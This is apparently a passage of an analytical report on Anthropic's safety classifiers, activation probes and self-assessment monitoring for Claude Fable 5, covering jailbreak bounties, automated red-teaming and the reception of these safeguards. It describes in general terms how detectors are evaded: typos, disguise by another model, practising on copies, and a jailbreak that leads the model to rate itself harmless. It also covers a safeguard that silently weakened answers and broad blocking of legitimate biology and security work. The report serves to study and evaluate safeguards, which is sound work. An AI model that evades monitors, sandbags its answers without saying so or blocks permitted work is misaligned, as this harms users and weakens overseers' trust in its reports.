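The programme's participants found four universal jailbreaks for the original pair and one for the exchange classifier, but none for that cascade or for the production system. According to a footnote in the paper, however, unnamed experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of external classifiers, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration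 with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that American and British government testers found a range of vulnerabilities in several versions of the classifiers, before and after release.

Automated attacks have since made the number of jailbreaks found by people look like an even less reliable measure of security. In an update dated 19 October 2026, Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with the best human bounty submissions on eight questions and three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. The automated system did better in 23 of the 24 combinations and equally well in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty programmes had run for weeks or months.

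Safeguards can also fail when a classifier makes no wrong decisions, because the software around it is faulty or because it is switched off. During the first bounty programme, a software fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the answer classifier had flagged the content. For a time, this made one report look like a universal jailbreak. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes a much larger gap, in which the biological-weapons classifiers were off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors, so red-teaming results for those classifiers don't apply to those exchanges.

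### Are internal representations harder to manipulate?

Anthropic says that an attacker can manipulate Claude's final output, but that "it's much harder to manipulate its internal representations". If so, a probe would be more secure than a text classifier, as well as using less compute.

This is plausible because the model has to identify the subject of a dangerous question to give a useful answer, so its activations must contain that information. A disguise that also hid the subject from the model would make the answer useless. The drop in GPQA scores fits this argument, although it doesn't show what happened to the activations.

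Yet an attacker can evade the probe without hiding the subject from the model. David and colleagues found that ordinary typing errors made a single-token probe miss far more malicious prompts, although models usually still understood the text. Anthropic's probe should be much less sensitive to such errors because it smooths its scores over many tokens.

Direct comparisons between probes and text classifiers also tend to count against the claim. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the probe Google selected did as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash on short attacks, but missed about twice as many as Gemini once another model had disguised them. When Aremu and colleagues let attackers practise against copies of the detectors, an ordinary probe missed more attacks than before, while two text classifiers missed slightly fewer. Anthropic's probe may well be more robust, because these probes were simpler and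 had different training data. But there is no sign that reading activations is enough to make a detector hard to fool.

Anthropic's probe benefits from secrecy because outsiders have no copy of Claude on which to train a substitute probe. They can still learn something from whether the system blocks an answer, but they can't tell which detector blocked it.

The red-teaming of the production system can't settle the question, because participants attacked the probe and the external classifier together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* doesn't report whether the one successful attack kept the probe's score too low to trigger a second check, or triggered the check but kept the combined score too low to be blocked. A direct test would have the same red-teamers attack the probe and the external classifier separately, with both set to refuse the same share of harmless requests.

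## Safety classifiers in service on Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners, mainly organisations that defend critical software. Claude Fable 5 has the same weights but went on general release, with extra safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

### Which safeguards use activations

The cybersecurity safeguard reads activations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes it as a cascade of a probe and an external classifier, modelled on the company's earlier cascade for weapons. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long tasks in which the model takes many steps on its own, since these make large-scale abuse possible.

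Three other new safeguards cover biology and chemistry, assistance with frontier AI development, and *distillation*, which means using one model's answers to train another. Anthropic calls these "classifiers" and does not say whether they read activations. We can't tell from the name, because the launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes all the classifiers as separate AI systems, including the one for cybersecurity. The biology safeguard may well include a probe, but its results can't count as evidence about probes. Even the cybersecurity results are for the whole system, including the model's own refusals.

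When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal with a reason, unless they opt in to the same fallback. Anthropic expected the safeguards to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false-positive rate.

The rate was much higher for some technical work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a programming test, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts fell back to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone. If the other attempts were unaffected, those that fell back scored about 18 points lower on average than they would have with Mythos 5. That is more than the 5.3-point gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. Switching models partway through may do some harm, the flagged tasks may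 be ones that Opus finds hard, and chance could explain part of the difference.

### Hidden limits on AI development

The safeguard for AI development originally let Fable 5 answer requests about building frontier language models, but made its answers less useful without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, which gave the methods as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". The last of these trains a small set of weights. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

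The word "or" leaves open whether the released version used steering. The revised card confirms only that the safeguard modified the model's capabilities at run time, which could describe any of the three methods. It also reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. Anthropic tracked these partly with probes and found no increase in apparent distress from the released version.

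Researchers objected strongly because a user who got a poor answer could not tell whether it had been deliberately weakened. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the practice plausibly conflicted with Claude's published constitution, under which Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. Anthropic apologised within two days and switched to a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. It revised the system card on 11 June to reflect the change.

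Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company as saying it hid the limits because a visible safeguard takes time to build, since people can test it for gaps and it has to be robust. The company added that a hidden safeguard can be narrower and raise fewer false alarms. Aremu and colleagues relied on a similar advantage when they assumed that attackers never learn whether an alarm has gone off. Unlike a silent alarm, though, Anthropic's hidden safeguard made the user's answer worse.

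### What got through in testing

Anthropic published several figures on harmful requests that its safeguards missed, but no miss rate for real traffic.

| Test | What got through |
|---|---|
| General harmful prompts, without a system prompt | 3.1% of answers gave harmful help |
| The same prompts on claude.ai | 1.5% of answers gave harmful help |
| Benchmark for exploiting software flaws | 3 of 410 attempts never flagged |
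| Automated attacker on short cyber tasks | 5% of tasks completed |
| Private bounty on Fable 5 | 0 successes in 2,000 submissions |
| Public bounty on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | 2 successes in about 100,000 attempts |

The general prompts covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without any of the added safeguards, Mythos 5 gave harmful help on 2.9% of them, so the new classifiers made no measurable difference. Most of these prompts were probably about subjects the classifiers don't cover.

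On the exploitation benchmark, the safeguards flagged over 99% of attempts, but they took an average of 27 turns to trigger, so the model could do some of the work before the block. The automated attacker is a harder test because it could go back and try again after each block. It completed 73% of its tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8 under those models' usual safeguards, so 5% is a large improvement.

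The bounty results are harder to interpret. If submissions were independent, no successes in 2,000 would suggest a success rate below about 0.15%, but participants could not automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. The much larger public programme used a different model and a probe trained on that model's activations, so it tested the design but not the probe used on Fable 5.

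Attackers who adapted their methods did better than those who reused known jailbreaks. The UK government's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak in a few hours that got answers to single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, the institute sometimes got the model to complete several steps of a longer task, but could not reliably get it to finish one. An unnamed partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests and got no harmful answers.

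### Suspension and return

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic objected at the time that it had received only verbal evidence of a potential, narrow jailbreak, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

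Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models the company tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak got past the safeguards without giving an attacker anything new. This is Anthropic's own assessment, though it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

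The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic doesn't say whether it retrained the probe, retrained the second stage or added a separate detector. The 99% figure covers one technique that the developers knew about when they trained the classifier, so it is weak evidence of how the system handles new ones. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

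Some of the false alarms are deliberate, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a zone of probably harmless requests, which it calls a *safety margin*. Suppose a detector scores requests from 0 to 1, and truly dangerous ones score at least 0.8. If the system blocks everything above 0.5, a jailbreak that lowers a dangerous request from 0.9 to 0.6 still fails. One that lowers a borderline request from 0.55 to 0.45 succeeds, but the attacker gains little. The system also blocks every legitimate request that scores between 0.5 and 0.8. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it says the Amazon finding falls inside the margin.

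### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

The dispute showed that developers and governments had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, on which it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four things:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
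- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain it.

The sum gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise the sum sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise it, for instance if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

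Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell would have been serious before any other tool could find it, but would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects it.

This scale is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but a jailbreak's rating can fall as rival models improve, even if an attacker could do just as much damage with it. The rating also depends heavily on who judges the capability gain. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the gain was about zero, so the scale would probably rate that finding at or near the bottom, even though the government restricted two models over it.

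### The cost to legitimate users

Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are designed to block clearly criminal requests, such as help with ransomware, and some ordinary professional work. One example is penetration testing, in which a security expert tries to break into a client's systems with permission. Anthropic plans to block such work until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows to be legitimate. The classifiers also block a large fraction of lower-risk security work, as part of the safety margin.

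Biology users fared worse, because Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when Fable 5 was asked "What is protein?" the day after launch, the weaker model answered. That question soon worked normally, but the broad restriction lasted about two months.

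On 7 August Anthropic announced an update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now trigger far fewer fallbacks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model (Opus 5 at the time of the update), so Fable 5 remains unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

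Fallbacks can decrease because the classifier raises fewer false alarms or because it misses dangerous requests more often. If 1,000 fallbacks included 20 dangerous requests, the 150 left after an 85% cut could include all 20 or none. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but did not give a miss rate.

### Self-assessment

Since June, Anthropic has also had Claude assess the safety of its own conversations, using a method described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking for the assessment. The model writes whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, whether the model refused, and a one-sentence reason.

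On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, which is also a language model, so harm that classifier missed doesn't lower the figure. The priority score is important because even a 1% false-positive rate produces many false alarms on a large service.

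Like a probe, self-assessment reuses computation the model has already done. A transformer stores intermediate results for every earlier token in its key-value cache as it answers, so it can assess the conversation without processing it again. But self-assessment also has to run the whole model on the added instruction and every token of the verdict, which a probe does not. If the instruction and verdict total 50 tokens after a 5,000-token conversation, they add roughly 1% to the computation.

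The Chinese news site Ifeng reports in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) that the measured compute overhead on real traffic is under 2%. This is close to the roughly 1% that Anthropic estimated for its whole probe cascade on Claude Opus 4. A probe alone adds far less.

The extra computation lets the classifier draw on the model's general understanding. Ifeng reports that in tests on four models of different sizes, the share of harmful conversations caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. Detection also hardly fell when researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data. This is more encouraging than the results from probes that failed on unfamiliar datasets, though the tests were too different to compare directly.

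Self-assessment is much weaker as a live defence, where it reduced the success rate of attacks only from 79% to 54%. Attackers can see which requests are blocked and keep changing their approach. Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment without showing users the results, groups the flags by organisation each day and sends accounts with repeated serious flags to its safety staff. This has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed, including more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer. But self-assessment runs only after the model has answered, whereas a probe can stop an answer partway through.

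O'Shei (2026) points out in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a jailbreak that gets the model to help may also lead it to assess the conversation as harmless, whereas a separate classifier is at least isolated from the model's state. Probes share some of this weakness, but they don't depend on the manipulated model to write an honest verdict.

Anthropic also released the next version in two forms with different levels of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, Claude Fable 5.1, the form for general use, again has additional safeguards that prevent it from performing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.
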